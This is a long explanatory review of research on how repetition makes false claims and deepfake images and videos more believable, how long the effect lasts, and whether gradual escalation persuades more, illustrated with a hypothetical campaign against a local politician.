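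Repetition can also backfire if people notice a motive. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback in which people read a newspaper interview where the speaker claimed one, three, five or seven times that microcredits had reduced poverty. Repetition made the claim more believable, but it also made the interview look like an attempt to persuade, and readers trusted the speaker less and resisted the claim. Unlike trivia statements, which have no obvious motive, twelve clips that all damage the same politician might also look like an attempt to persuade.

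### How long the effect lasts

Henderson and colleagues tested the same people immediately after the exposure phase and again after a day, a week and a month. The study was a registered report, which means the journal accepted the plan before the researchers collected the data, so publication didn't depend on the results. They analysed data from 567 people, 507 of whom completed the last session. Each statement from the exposure phase appeared in only one of the four tests, so that no test could refresh people's memory for a later one.

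| Time since exposure | Old statements | New statements | Difference | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 4.12 | 0.68 | 100% |
| One day | 4.53 | 4.14 | 0.39 | 57% |
| One week | 4.41 | 4.14 | 0.27 | 40% |
| One month | 4.28 | 4.14 | 0.14 | 21% |

More than 40% of the effect of repetition was gone after one day. After a month, the effect was small (about a tenth of an SD) but still reliably above zero. Ratings of new statements hardly changed, so the decline came from lower ratings of the repeated ones.

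The effect of repetition shrank over time. This counts against some psychologists' proposal that people forget where they read a statement, attribute it to a better source and so believe it more as time passes. The decline is consistent with explanations based on fluency or familiarity, since both feelings fade.

Pooled data do not show this pattern clearly. In a 2010 meta-analysis, the effect was 0.48 SD for tests on the same day, 0.43 within a week and 0.48 after longer delays. Ye and colleagues found 0.46 with no delay, 0.33 later the same day, 0.36 within a week and 0.25 after more than a week. No consistent trend remained after they accounted for the studies' other features.

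The likely reason is that a meta-analysis compares different studies, and studies with different delays differ in other ways too. Suppose one laboratory tests headlines after five minutes, another tests trivia after a month, and both find an effect of 0.2. Comparing them would suggest that time makes no difference, although each laboratory might have found a steep decline if it had tested its own participants twice. Only three studies in the 2010 analysis varied the delay within the study, and the shortest delay in any of them was a week, by which time most of the fading had happened in Henderson's data.

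In some experiments, the effect of repetition may instead grow with delay. If judging the truth of a statement protects people from the effect for only a couple of days, studies that begin with such a judgement should find little effect at first and more later. Averaging these studies with ones in which the effect fades would make it seem to change less with delay. Ye and colleagues agree that they cannot isolate the effect of delay with their data, and that there are too few studies of each kind to detect such a mix of trends.

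The effect of a single exposure probably fades quickly, since a controlled comparison is better evidence on this point than a pooled one, but the exact rate is less certain. A week after one showing, Hassan and Barber found an advantage of 0.51 points on a six-point scale, while Henderson and colleagues found 0.27 on a seven-point scale. The studies used different statements and recruited from different countries, and Hassan and Barber's samples were about a tenth the size of Henderson and colleagues'.

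For the fifth claim, the more important gap is that none of these experiments combined many exposures with a long wait afterward. Hassan and Barber waited a week after the last exposure, and the longest wait in the text-message study was eight days. A belief built by twelve exposures may fade as fast as one built by a single exposure, or it may last much longer, and Ana's case depends on which is true.

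### Who is affected

An average effect of 0.37 could mean that everyone shifts slightly or that a few people shift a lot. *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time* (De keersmaecker, Wiernik and colleagues, 2025) examined this in two experiments with 113 and 430 people. Each person made 200 truth judgements across five sessions over 33 days, 108,600 in total. This gave the researchers enough data to check whether someone who was easily swayed in one session was also easily swayed in the others.

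The effect of repetition ranged from almost none in some people to large in others, and these differences were stable over a month. People who said they preferred things that are easy to process tended to be more susceptible, but this preference was only a modest predictor. The researchers found no one who consistently became more sceptical with repetition.

The group average could therefore understate a campaign's effect on the most susceptible viewers. Repetition might barely affect Ana, in which case twelve clips would do little through this route, or it might affect her strongly.

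### Claims that resist repetition

Experiments have weakened, but not overturned, psychologists' long-held assumption that repetition makes a claim seem truer only when people don't know whether it is true. On that assumption, if Ana knew for certain that Cole had no say over contracts, she would rely on that knowledge however familiar the accusation felt.

Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille (2022), in *Is Earth a Perfect Square?*, describe a 2015 study by Fazio and colleagues that used statements such as "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth", which most people know to be false. The study compared two models of how people judge whether a statement is true. In the first, people check their knowledge and rely on fluency, the feeling that a statement is easy to process, only if they find nothing. In the second, people rely on fluency first and consult their knowledge only when the statement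 does not feel easy or when they discount that feeling. Only the second model fitted the answers, so people apparently can know that a statement is false and still not use that knowledge when judging it.

Fazio, Rand and Pennycook (2019), in *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements*, argued from a simulation and an experiment that repetition raises belief in all statements, but that the rise is hard to see when a statement is very plausible or very implausible. An earlier study had found no effect for statements such as "The Earth is a perfect square". If participants can answer only "true" or "false", someone whose confidence in a square Earth rises from 1% to 4% will answer "false" both times.

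Lacassagne and colleagues therefore used a finer scale, from −50 (definitely false) to 50 (definitely true), and showed each absurd statement five times. Their 232 participants gave new statements an average of −43.57 and repeated ones −41.21. The rise was real but only slightly more than two points out of a hundred, and repeated statements stayed firmly on the false side. About 53% of participants rated the repeated statements as truer, 19% showed no difference and 28% rated them as less true. Some of those reversals are probably noise, since each person rated only eight statements of each kind and De keersmaecker and colleagues found no stable reversals. If Ana found an accusation ridiculous, hearing it five times would barely make it seem truer to her, so a claim's starting plausibility matters much more than how often she hears it.

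Repetition can make claims seem truer even to people with strong opposing views. In *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024) showed people who accept climate science a mixture of claims and tested them 15 minutes later. On a six-point scale, a single earlier exposure raised their ratings of climate-sceptical claims from 2.88 to 3.37 in one experiment and from 3.18 to 3.78 in another. Ratings rose even among the 36 people whom a standard questionnaire classed as "Alarmed" about the climate, from 2.97 to 3.50, the midpoint of the scale.

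Repetition therefore affects claims that run against people's politics, which makes this finding more relevant to Cole than findings about ocean trivia. The experiments were small, with 47 and 110 participants after the researchers excluded many for looking up answers or failing a bot check. In both, claims that agreed with participants' views gained somewhat more (0.75 and 0.86 points) than claims that contradicted them (0.49 and 0.60). The difference was not statistically significant, but samples of that size could easily miss a moderate one. The experiments also tested people after only 15 minutes, when the effect is near its strongest.

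Repetition affects opinions differently from factual claims, depending on whether people notice that they are opinions. Riesthuis and Woods rewrote trivia into statements such as "The refrigerator was the greatest invention of the 1700s". When participants first sorted the statements into facts and opinions, repetition raised their ratings of false factual statements from 3.84 to 4.33 on a seven-point scale but did not raise their ratings of opinions (3.99 for new ones and 3.93 for repeated ones). Repeated opinions that people had correctly identified as opinions scored lower than new ones. Repetition also had no effect on ratings of political opinions.

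In a third experiment, other participants sorted the same kinds of statement by topic, and repetition raised ratings of political opinions too, from 4.71 to 4.83. This rise was smaller than the 0.2 points that Riesthuis and Woods had chosen in advance as the smallest difference that would matter, although their data could not rule out a larger one. Because each experiment had separately recruited participants, differences between the groups could explain part of the contrast. Still, the contrast fits with the protection that comes from judging truth first. For example, a viewer who thinks "that's just his enemies talking" has judged the claim before it can become familiar.

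A fabricated recording makes this kind of sorting harder. Ana can treat a commentator's claim that Cole is corrupt as an opinion, but a recording in which Cole himself seems to say that he steers contracts to a friend looks like evidence of a fact.

### Repetition and moral judgement

Repetition also changes how people judge spreading false news. Effron and Raj (2019), in *Misinformation and Morality*, found that people considered a fake headline less unethical to publish and share if they had seen it before. This happened even when a label clearly marked the headline as false and participants did not believe it.

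Orchinik, Bhui and Rand (2025) tested the finding again in a registered report, *Replicability and generalizability of the repeated exposure effect on moral condemnation*. They report "a clear conceptual replication", meaning that the same pattern appeared in a study that did not exactly copy the original. Because they fixed their plan in advance, their result is much less likely than the original to be a product of selective publication.

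If people condemn a familiar falsehood less, they may be more willing to share it and slower to object when others do. Repetition could then lead to more repetition without any effort from the campaign's organisers, even among viewers who know that the clip is fake. This bears on the first claim, that clips reach the same person repeatedly.

Repetition may soften people's judgment of the wrongdoing in a story as well as of the act of sharing it. In another text-message experiment, 607 American adults received news headlines about corporate misconduct during their daily lives. After 15 days, they rated the misconduct they had read about repeatedly as less unethical than misconduct that was new to them. If this carried over to Ana's town, three months of clips could leave her more convinced that Cole is corrupt but less outraged about it, and a survey that measured only her belief would miss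 the drop in outrage.

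## Does repetition work for fake images and video?

Repetition makes fake pictures seem more real, much as it makes false statements seem truer. The evidence for fake video is thinner and mixed. Four research teams, publishing between 2024 and 2026, studied how people respond to deepfakes or AI-generated images they have seen before. The teams variously measured whether images seemed real, whether a clip's claim seemed accurate, what viewers thought of the politician on screen, and whether viewers could pick out the fakes. They showed the same material each time, whereas Cole's clips change every week. The results therefore bear mainly on the third of the five claims, that each exposure moves belief a little, and only indirectly on whether the effects of slowly changing clips add up.

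### Do fakes seem more real the second time?

The clearest evidence concerns still images. In the registered report *Does repetition increase the credibility of AI-generated images?*, Grinfeld, De keersmaecker and colleagues (2026) adapted the standard illusory truth experiment to genuine photographs and AI-generated images. Participants judged whether each image showed a real object or event, according to *Seeing Is Believing?*, an account from the lead researcher's university, Tel Aviv University. They rated repeated images as more credible than new ones, and it made no difference whether an image was genuine or AI-generated. The effect appeared across many categories of image and varied little from one image to another, so a few unusual pictures cannot explain it.

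The experiment measured credibility, and the pictures carried no accusation. If Ana keeps seeing a fake photograph of Cole having dinner with a builder, the result suggests that she will become more inclined to think the dinner took place. Whether she then concludes that he steers contracts to the builder depends on what else she has heard.

Being sceptical in general did not protect people from the effect of repetition, which was stronger in participants who generally rated images as less credible. Tel Aviv University suggests that cautious people may rely more on repetition as a sign of truth. Another possible explanation is that people who already rate most images near the top of the scale have little room to rate repeated ones higher.

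Grinfeld and colleagues leave open why the effect occurs. The university's account calls it the mere exposure effect, but psychologists usually reserve that name for the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. In Ana's case, if repetition only made the clips more credible, twelve of them would damage Cole, but if it also made his face more likeable, that would offset some of the damage.

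*Social Media News Use Amplifies the Illusory Truth Effects of Viral Deepfakes* (Ahmed, Bee and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern with deepfakes that had gone viral. The survey covered 8,070 people in eight countries, which NTU Singapore's *Repeated exposure to deepfakes makes you more likely to believe their claims* (2025) lists as the United States, China and six countries in South-East Asia. Participants watched four deepfakes, one each of Mark Zuckerberg, Vladimir Putin, Tom Cruise and Kim Kardashian. In the Kardashian clip, she seems to say that she manipulates people online for money. People who said they had seen a clip before rated its claim as more accurate than people seeing it for the first time. This held in all eight countries, for both political and non-political clips.

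Despite the university's headline, the survey cannot show that earlier exposure caused the difference, because participants reported that exposure themselves. Someone who finds a clip convincing may wrongly feel that they have seen it before. Suppose that none of 1,000 participants has seen the Kardashian clip before, and that 500 of them find it convincing. If 20% of the convinced and 5% of the unconvinced mistakenly say they have seen it, 125 people will report earlier exposure, and 100 of them (80%) will find the clip convincing. Among the other 875 people, 400 (46%) will find it convincing. The survey would then show a large apparent effect of repetition even though nobody had seen the clip before.

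Such mistakes do happen. In an Irish experiment described at the end of this section, between 6% and 25% of participants remembered a political event that the researchers had invented. Other errors could instead hide part of a real effect. People who saw a viral deepfake on social media may also have seen a post exposing it, which would make them less likely to believe it.

The gap between earlier and first-time viewers was larger among people who relied mainly on social media for news, and high cognitive ability did not protect them. Heavy social media users plausibly see more deepfakes, but they may also differ from other people in how much they trust what appears there. The survey is a sign that the laboratory pattern is at least compatible with real clips and real audiences, but it adds little evidence that repetition causes belief.

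### When viewers learn which clips are fake

Participants in the image experiment judged the pictures without help, whereas those in *Fooling the Mind Twice* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) learned after each answer whether the video was real. The 110 participants, recruited online, judged 40 short videos, half of them fake, as real or fake. They then judged the same 40 videos again in a new order. Later, they repeated the whole procedure with 40 videos from a second collection.

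| Collection | Measure | First time | Second time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FakeAVCeleb | Correct answers | 63.3% | 68.0% |
| FakeAVCeleb | Fakes taken for real | 49.0% | 38.8% |
| FakeAVCeleb | Real videos taken for fake | 24.5% | 25.2% |
| DFDC | Correct answers | 59.5% | 68.2% |
| DFDC | Fakes taken for real | 53.4% | 38.6% |
| DFDC | Real videos taken for fake | 27.6% | 25.1% |

Accuracy rose by 4.7 percentage points for one collection and 8.6 for the other because people caught more fakes. They rejected real videos at almost the same rate as before, so they had not simply become more likely to answer "fake".

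These are small gains for people who had already learned the right answer to every question. If participants answered correctly whenever they remembered the answer, and otherwise judged as well as they had the first time, the gains would mean that they remembered about 13% of the answers for the first collection and 21% for the second. Of the judgements that were right the first time, 18% in one collection and 20% in the other were wrong the second time. Some of these reversals come from guessing, since people who guess twice often give different answers. Participants were also overconfident, rating their own accuracy at about 77% when it was about 65%.

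The experiment had no group that saw the videos twice without learning the answers, so it cannot separate the effects of repetition and feedback. Repetition alone might have made the fakes more convincing, as it did for images, and feedback more than offset this, or repetition might have had no effect. Hashmi and colleagues say that their findings do not demonstrate an illusory truth effect. Because the second round used the same videos as the first, it is also unclear whether participants got better at spotting deepfakes or only remembered some of the videos.

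Ana's position is harder than theirs in one way, because she seldom gets an immediate, reliable verdict on each clip in a feed. If she learns that a clip is fake, the study gives little reason to expect her to recognise it a month later.

Experience with one fake may also affect how people handle the next. In a two-wave online experiment, Choi (2026, *The Modality-Congruent Carryover Effect*) showed participants fake celebrity news as text or video. Choi found that difficulty judging whether the first item was authentic carried over to how people responded to later fakes, but only when the later item was in the same format. A campaign made entirely of video would meet that condition. This is one of the few results about a sequence of different fakes, and it concerns viewers' confidence and susceptibility more than any particular belief.

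### Repetition and a politician's reputation

*Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to Ana's case. Participants saw a political deepfake, some of them twice, and answered questions on three occasions. The study appeared in *Communication Research* in March 2026, but the fieldwork dates from 2021.

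*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants were randomly assigned to watch either a genuine political address or a manipulated one, and they answered questions at the start, two days later and three days after that. The American deepfake made Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, seem to sympathise with the rioters who broke into the US Capitol in January 2021. The Dutch one made Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, seem to give an extreme speech against immigrants.

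Viewers in both countries rated the deepfakes as far less believable than the genuine videos, but still thought less of the politicians afterwards. Ratings fell most among people who had supported the politicians. Opponents' ratings were already low, so they had little room to fall. The deepfakes did not change people's wider political views. Americans did not view the Capitol riot more favourably after watching a deepfake of Pelosi defending it.

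Seeing the video a second time further damaged Pelosi's reputation but did not make the video more believable. Petrova reports the extra damage only for the American participants, and a result found in only one of two countries could be due to chance. Repetition affected the believability of images differently, and the video's content may explain the difference. Pelosi's supposed words were wildly out of character, and people rate absurd statements as only very slightly truer after repetition. The next section discusses the size of each step, including whether more plausible fakes gain more from repetition.

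The drop in Pelosi's ratings also counts against the idea that seeing a person's face more often makes viewers like them. If familiarity did make her more likeable, what she seemed to say outweighed that effect.

By the end of the week, the harm had largely faded in both countries. If that held for Ana, each clip of Cole would lose most of its effect on his reputation before the next one arrived, and twelve weekly clips would hurt him little more than one. But her case could differ. Pelosi had been a national figure for decades, so viewers had many other impressions of her, while Ana may know little about Cole beyond the clips. The videos in the experiment used voice actors and had visible glitches, and today's fakes are smoother. Participants also saw the same clip again, so the second viewing gave them no new accusation to think about.

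### Why a fake can fail to convince and still do damage

In these studies, repetition made images more credible, worsened attitudes towards a politician without making a video more credible, and did not change wider political beliefs. These results are compatible because credibility, attitudes and beliefs don't always change together.

Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, measured all three in one experiment, with a single viewing. They showed each of 802 Austrians one of four versions of a social media post about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. One version paired a genuine clip, in which she talks about the importance of Christian values in Europe, with an accurate caption. The other three had a caption falsely claiming that she had admitted that only Christian refugees from Ukraine were welcome. Of these, one used the genuine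 clip, one used a "cheapfake" made with ordinary editing by adding her words from other interviews, and one used a deepfake, made with a phone app and a voice imitator, in which she seems to say that Christian refugees are particularly welcome.

| Version | Credibility of the post | Belief that she favours Christian refugees | Her integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine clip, true caption | 3.78 | 3.47 | 4.06 |
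| Genuine clip, false caption | 3.36 | 3.87 | 3.85 |
| Cheapfake | 3.28 | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Deepfake | 2.73 | 4.01 | 3.54 |

All the scales run from 1 to 7. (The paper prints the deepfake's credibility as 2.37, but its confidence intervals and effect sizes all imply 2.73, so the last two digits are probably swapped.) The deepfake was the least credible version, yet people who saw it believed the false claim about von der Leyen more strongly than people who saw the genuine post, and rated her integrity lower, both by 0.30 SD. The cheapfake also strengthened the false belief, but the genuine clip with the false caption made no reliable difference to belief or integrity ratings.

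The belief result depends on one survey item that resembles an earlier question about what the post had said, so some people may have reported what the video said instead of what they believed. No version increased belief in three other false statements, which were about the EU and its politicians in general. No earlier question resembled the integrity ratings, so that result does not have the same problem.

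People who distrust a video may still be moved by it without making any error. Suppose Ana rates Cole at 6 out of 10, thinks there is a 25% chance that a clip of him is real, and would rate him at 2 if she were sure it was. Weighing the two possibilities gives 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5, so she marks him down by a point even though she believes the clip is probably fake. If this explanation is right, lowering a clip's credibility should also reduce the damage, but the evidence is against that. Fact-checks made the Pelosi and Buma videos less believable without repairing the politicians' reputations. Weikmann and colleagues also looked for signs that credibility mediated the effect on belief and found none.

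People can remember what they saw or heard while forgetting where it came from. Weikmann and colleagues suggest that seeing and hearing von der Leyen say the words stayed with viewers and overrode their doubts about the video. This explanation would be more convincing if the researchers had questioned people some days later. Half of the participants finished the whole survey in under nine minutes, which left very little time to forget that a video had looked fake.

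Viewers may also have thought that the recording was fake but matched the speaker's real opinion. Von der Leyen is a Christian Democrat, the original clip was about Christianity, and news outlets had reported discrimination against people of colour fleeing Ukraine. A viewer could reasonably conclude that she had never said those words but probably thought something like them. Ana might likewise decide that a clip of Cole is doctored and still take it as a comment on how the town gives out contracts. This cannot explain the drop in Pelosi's ratings, though, because hardly anyone would suspect her of secretly supporting the rioters. Her ratings may have fallen because viewers had just heard something repellent in what sounded like her voice. No experiment has separated these explanations.

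Viewers seem to react more strongly the more the words clash with what they want from the politician. Pelosi's and Buma's supporters reacted more than their opponents. In an unplanned analysis by Weikmann and colleagues, people with stronger anti-immigration attitudes lowered their ratings of von der Leyen more after the deepfake, in which she welcomes refugees. Most voters dislike corruption, so most of Cole's constituents would care about his supposed confession.

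A campaign could fail on one of these outcomes and succeed on another. A researcher who asked only whether the clips looked real would record a failure even if Cole's popularity fell every week.

### Does video add anything to text?

Most direct comparisons have found little or no difference between how well video and text persuade. Researchers have long expected video to persuade better, because people tend to trust material that resembles the real world. If they are right, the findings about repeated sentences would understate what repeated deepfakes can do.

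For *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger worked with industry partners and a professional actor to make new deepfakes of American public officials. They compared these with similar misinformation in other formats and found the videos about as credible as text headlines or audio. *Deepfakes Fool Voters — But Not More Than Headlines or Audio*, a summary of the study, gives the sample as 5,750 people, representative of the United States. With a sample that large, the researchers would probably have noticed any sizeable advantage for video.

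The Irish experiment mentioned earlier, *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream* (Murphy, Ching and colleagues, 2025), also tested memory and voting. A first-year undergraduate made the deepfakes using only tools that anyone can find online. The 443 participants encountered an invented scandal about one of two Irish politicians, Simon Harris or Mary Lou McDonald, between two true news stories. Some read it as text, some heard synthetic audio and some watched a video. The researchers then asked participants whether they remembered the event and whether they would vote for the politician.

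*Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters, but may not beat plain text* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that 6% of those who read the text remembered the invented event, compared with 14% for audio or video deepfakes and 25% for a video that the student had made with a paid service. Murphy and colleagues nevertheless conclude that deepfakes were not consistently more effective than text. The samples were small. If the participants divided evenly among text, audio, free video and paid video, each group had about 110 people, and 6% of them is six or seven.

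The results for voting were also inconsistent. The paid deepfake reduced willingness to vote for Harris by 23%, according to Hedrih, and audio alone reduced it by 31% (the paper's abstract says "up to 20%"). The deepfakes had no effect on willingness to vote for McDonald. If audio reduces support at least as much as video, seeing the face move adds little, and if one scandal reduces support and another does not, the story matters more than the format. When asked directly, 76% to 78% of participants identified the invented stories as fake, but a third also rejected a true one.

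A week later, after the researchers had told them which story was false, 300 of the participants returned. When the story came up again, between 86% and 92% recognised it as fake, and the study found no lasting change in their beliefs or memories. This shows that the explanation worked, but not how long the false memories would have lasted without it, so the result is little evidence about the fifth claim. It also contrasts with the small gains that Hashmi and colleagues found, perhaps because people remember a full explanation of one or two political stories better than 40 one-word verdicts on clips of strangers.

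The Journal, an Irish news site, reported on another experiment at University College Cork, in which more than 2,000 people saw a deepfake of an Irish politician among real news stories. As in the study above, some people formed false memories of what they had watched.

Real videos with false captions may have more of an advantage over text than AI-generated images do. *Beyond textual disinformation* (Hameleers and van der Meer, 2026) compared text, AI-generated still images and misleadingly captioned real videos in an experiment with 982 Americans, using false stories about the disappearance of flight MH370 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The visual versions did not generally outperform the text. Participants found the real videos more credible and engaging than text only for the Ukraine story, a subject about which many Americans already had strong feelings.

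Taken as a whole, the research on deepfakes was still immature when Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025), in *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, reviewed it. Their search in April 2024 began with 2,004 papers and ended with 22 that had tested people. Only six compared deepfakes with another format, and their results conflicted:

- Two found that deepfakes created false memories no more often than text did.
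- Two found that deepfakes were no more credible than text.
- Two found that deepfakes were more vivid and more credible than text, with or without a photograph.

All 22 studies measured the effect only right after viewing, so until recently there was no evidence on whether a deepfake's effect lasts. The three-wave study of Pelosi and Buma begins to provide some.

One limit on the conclusion that video adds little is that most of these comparisons concern credibility or memory. In Weikmann's experiment, the deepfake was the least credible version but the only one that reliably lowered von der Leyen's ratings. A deepfake could therefore match a headline on credibility and still do more harm to a reputation. The experiment does not settle this, because the difference in effect between the deepfake and the falsely captioned genuine clip was too small to be reliable.

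The second is the quality of the fakes. The von der Leyen deepfake came from a phone app in 2022 or 2023, the Pelosi and Buma videos used voice actors, and the fakes that Hashmi's participants judged come from collections released around 2020 and 2021. Better tools may matter, since the paid service in the Irish study produced more false memories than the free tools. Perceived realism was also linked to belief in a study of still images. Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025), in *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, showed 212 Americans 20 false headlines with AI-generated pictures and 20 true ones with real photographs. On scales from 0 to 10, each extra point of realism that a person saw in a picture was associated with 0.36 points more belief in its false headline, and each extra point for how strongly the picture seemed to support the headline was associated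 with 0.29 points more.

Guo and colleagues did not assign these ratings, so they may partly reflect something else, such as how plausible the scene was to begin with. The study shows which pictures go with more belief, but not whether a picture raises belief compared with no picture, because no group read the headlines alone. It also bears on repetition by accident, because its 212 participants had already seen every headline and picture once, while rating the pictures, before they rated their belief in the headlines. On the standard account, this should have raised their belief. Yet they believed the false headlines less (4.14) than a separate group of 150 people who were seeing them for the first time (4.41). Close inspection at the first encounter may have outweighed the familiarity, much as judging a written claim protects people when they see it again. The difference was small, and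 the two groups took part in separate experiments.

Video may matter less for persuasion than for the first of the five claims, that clips reach the same person repeatedly. Among the papers that Ching and colleagues reviewed, people said they were more willing to share deepfakes than either cheapfakes or fake audio, and the studies that found deepfakes more vivid than text also found greater willingness to engage with them. These were stated intentions, and nobody checked what participants actually shared. But a platform such as TikTok consists almost entirely of video, so a text version of Cole's confession might never appear in Ana's feed, even if it could persuade her just as well.

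## Do small steps persuade more than one large change?

The studies of repeated deepfakes showed people the same clip again, but each of Ana's clips goes a little further than the one before. The idea is that she would dismiss Cole's confession if it came first but might accept it after eleven milder clips. This bears on the fourth claim, that the movements add up. No published experiment appears to have compared a gradual series of deepfakes with one that makes its strongest claim at once. The evidence therefore comes from general research on persuasion and advertising, and from a few experiments with a single deepfake.

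### Why a distant message might fail

The psychologists Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland developed social judgment theory in the 1950s and early 1960s. It holds that people judge a message by its distance from what they already think. The positions a person finds acceptable make up their latitude of acceptance, those they find objectionable make up their latitude of rejection, and those in between make up their latitude of non-commitment.

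Sherif, in *Some Needed Concepts in the Study of Social Attitudes*, describes how to measure these ranges. In the month before the 1956 US presidential election, 406 students read nine statements, ranging from the view that a Republican victory was absolutely essential to the view that a Democratic victory was. Each student marked the most acceptable statement, any others they could accept, the most objectionable one, and any others they objected to. Two students with the same favourite could differ in how many other statements they would accept, and a single average score would not show that difference.

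Sherif expected people with strong commitments to reject more statements. In an earlier study, 300 students sorted 114 statements about the social position of Black Americans into as many categories as they liked. Those with strong views used few categories and put a disproportionate number of statements in the one furthest from their own position. To a committed person, a neutral statement can look hostile. By this logic, one of Cole's loyal supporters would reject an accusation that a resident with no opinion of him would consider.

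*Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* (2014) summarises the theory as predicting that a message hardly moves people if it is very close to their view or falls in their latitude of rejection. *Social Judgment Theory Based Model On Opinion Formation, Polarization And Evolution* (2013) puts the most persuasive position near the outer edge of what a person accepts. People also tend to see an acceptable message as closer to their own view than it is. A step can therefore be too small as well as too large. If Ana already thinks that Cole is a bit of a grumbler, the clip about auditors might only confirm it.

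### A toy model

A simple model shows when small steps would help. Suppose Ana rates the chance that Cole steers contracts to a friend on a scale from 0 to 100, and starts at 20. Each clip also has a position on that scale, namely the rating it would lead her to if she believed it completely. If d is the distance between the clip and her current rating, each exposure moves her by

0.2 × d × p, where p = 1 − d/w, and p never falls below zero.

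Here p is how much she accepts the clip, and w is the distance at which she stops accepting it at all. The 0.2 means that a clip she fully accepted would close a fifth of the gap.

Suppose a blunt clip is at 60, 40 points from Ana's position, and w is 50. On the first showing p is 0.2, so Ana moves 0.2 × 40 × 0.2 = 1.6 points. The clip is now 38.4 points away and slightly more acceptable to her, so the second showing moves her 1.8 points, the third 2.0 and the fourth 2.1. The four showings move her about 7.5 points in total. If w is 30, the clip is out of range and she doesn't move, however often she sees it.

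Now suppose Ana sees four clips, each 10 points ahead of her belief at the time. Each clip moves her 1.6 points if w is 50 and 1.33 points if w is 30. The table also shows a third campaign, whose clips are fixed at 30, 40, 50 and 60 regardless of how her belief changes. The table's last column assumes she fully accepts every clip.

| Four exposures | w = 30 | w = 50 | No cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
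| Same clip, 40 points from her starting point | 0 | 7.5 | 23.6 |
| Each clip 10 points ahead of her current rating | 5.3 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Clips at 30, 40, 50 and 60 | 3.2 | 8.6 | 16.4 |

Small steps that keep pace with Ana move her further than the blunt clip only if w is below about 48. With twelve exposures and a w of 50, the blunt clip moves her 26.5 points and the small steps move her 19.2. Gradual change is therefore more persuasive only if people readily reject messages far from their own views.

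The campaign with fixed positions is the closest to Cole's, because whoever posts the clips cannot see Ana's opinion and adjust the next clip. A series that looks gradual to its makers may therefore move too fast for the viewer. If w is 30, Ana has moved only 3.2 points by the third clip, and the fourth is too far from her opinion to affect her.

This is only an illustration. Nobody has measured w for deepfakes, the 0.2 is arbitrary, and the straight-line fall in p is one of many possible shapes. The model also leaves out forgetting and the possibility that Ana gets bored.

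### Where the cut-off might lie

The nearest published figure concerns written political opinions. In two surveys reported in *Data-Driven Modeling of U.S. Ideological Dynamics* (Sabin-Miller and Harding, 2025), a total of 804 Americans placed themselves and a series of political statements on a scale from −50 (most liberal) to 50 (most conservative) and rated how much they agreed with each statement. Agreement fell by about 0.78 points for each point of distance between the respondent and the statement, and reached neutral at a distance of roughly 30, under a third of the scale.

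If w were also about 30 for fake clips, small steps would have the advantage. But the surveys measured agreement with statements, not changes in opinion. Sabin-Miller and Harding consider it practically impossible to measure how far one statement moves someone's ideology, so their model assumes a rule for it. Agreement at a given distance also varied widely, since some statements were more convincing than others. A left-right scale for opinions is also a poor substitute for a scale of belief in an accusation.

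Other evidence suggests that persuasion declines more gradually with distance. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026) examined a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and give a mark called a delta to any comment that changes it. Commenters whose usual values were further from the poster's earned fewer deltas, but the odds were only about 8% lower for each extra standard deviation of distance. The analysis assumed a steady decline, so it could not have revealed a sharp cut-off. Commenters also choose whom to answer, which may have affected the result. People who post there have invited others to change their minds, which Ana has not.

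Rejecting a message might push a person's opinion away from it. The model stops p at zero, but if p could go negative, a clip too far from Ana's view would push her back towards trusting Cole. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. The first experiment in *Is there negative social influence?* (2014) supported positive influence, meaning people's opinions moved towards those of others.

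Bonomi (2024), in *Disagreement Spillovers*, found something closer to a backlash in survey experiments with roughly 6,500 American adults. Some read an argument for an economic policy by itself, and others read it alongside a stance on a moral or social issue. Among people who disagreed with that stance, support for the economic policy was 13 to 20 percentage points lower than when the argument appeared alone. In some cases, support fell below its level before they read anything. Adding a stance that people agreed with did not increase support.

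Bonomi's explanation is that people distance themselves from a speaker whose identity clashes with theirs. With a deepfake, viewers could distance themselves from either the person it depicts or the account that posted it. If a clip disgusts Ana and she blames Cole, the campaign has succeeded. But if she blames the account, she may also discount its earlier clips.

### How far a deepfake can stray from the truth

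*Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024) reports an experiment with 1,187 people in the United States and the Netherlands, using deepfakes meant to discredit a prominent Democratic politician. Viewers found a deepfake with a plausible message substantially more credible than deepfakes with implausible ones, but the implausible deepfakes hurt the politician's standing more. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking found the deepfakes less credible.

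*How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?* (Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber, 2025) examined viewers' reactions in their own words. Its 601 American participants, surveyed in July 2022, are probably the American half of the same experiment, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Each person saw one video of Nancy Pelosi. In the plausible deepfake, she called for Democrats and Republicans to come closer together, as she had in similar real statements. In the two implausible ones, she attacked her own party or praised her opponents. All the videos used the same footage, and a control group saw a genuine one.

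The researchers then asked for general thoughts on the video without mentioning credibility, because a question about whether it was real would have made people suspicious. They sorted the answers into four groups:

| Response | Plausible deepfake | Implausible deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the video as genuine | 69.6% | 38.5% |
| Doubted it | 7.4% | 18.7% |
| Felt sure it was fake | 3.7% | 20.5% |
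| Commented on something else | 19.3% | 22.3% |

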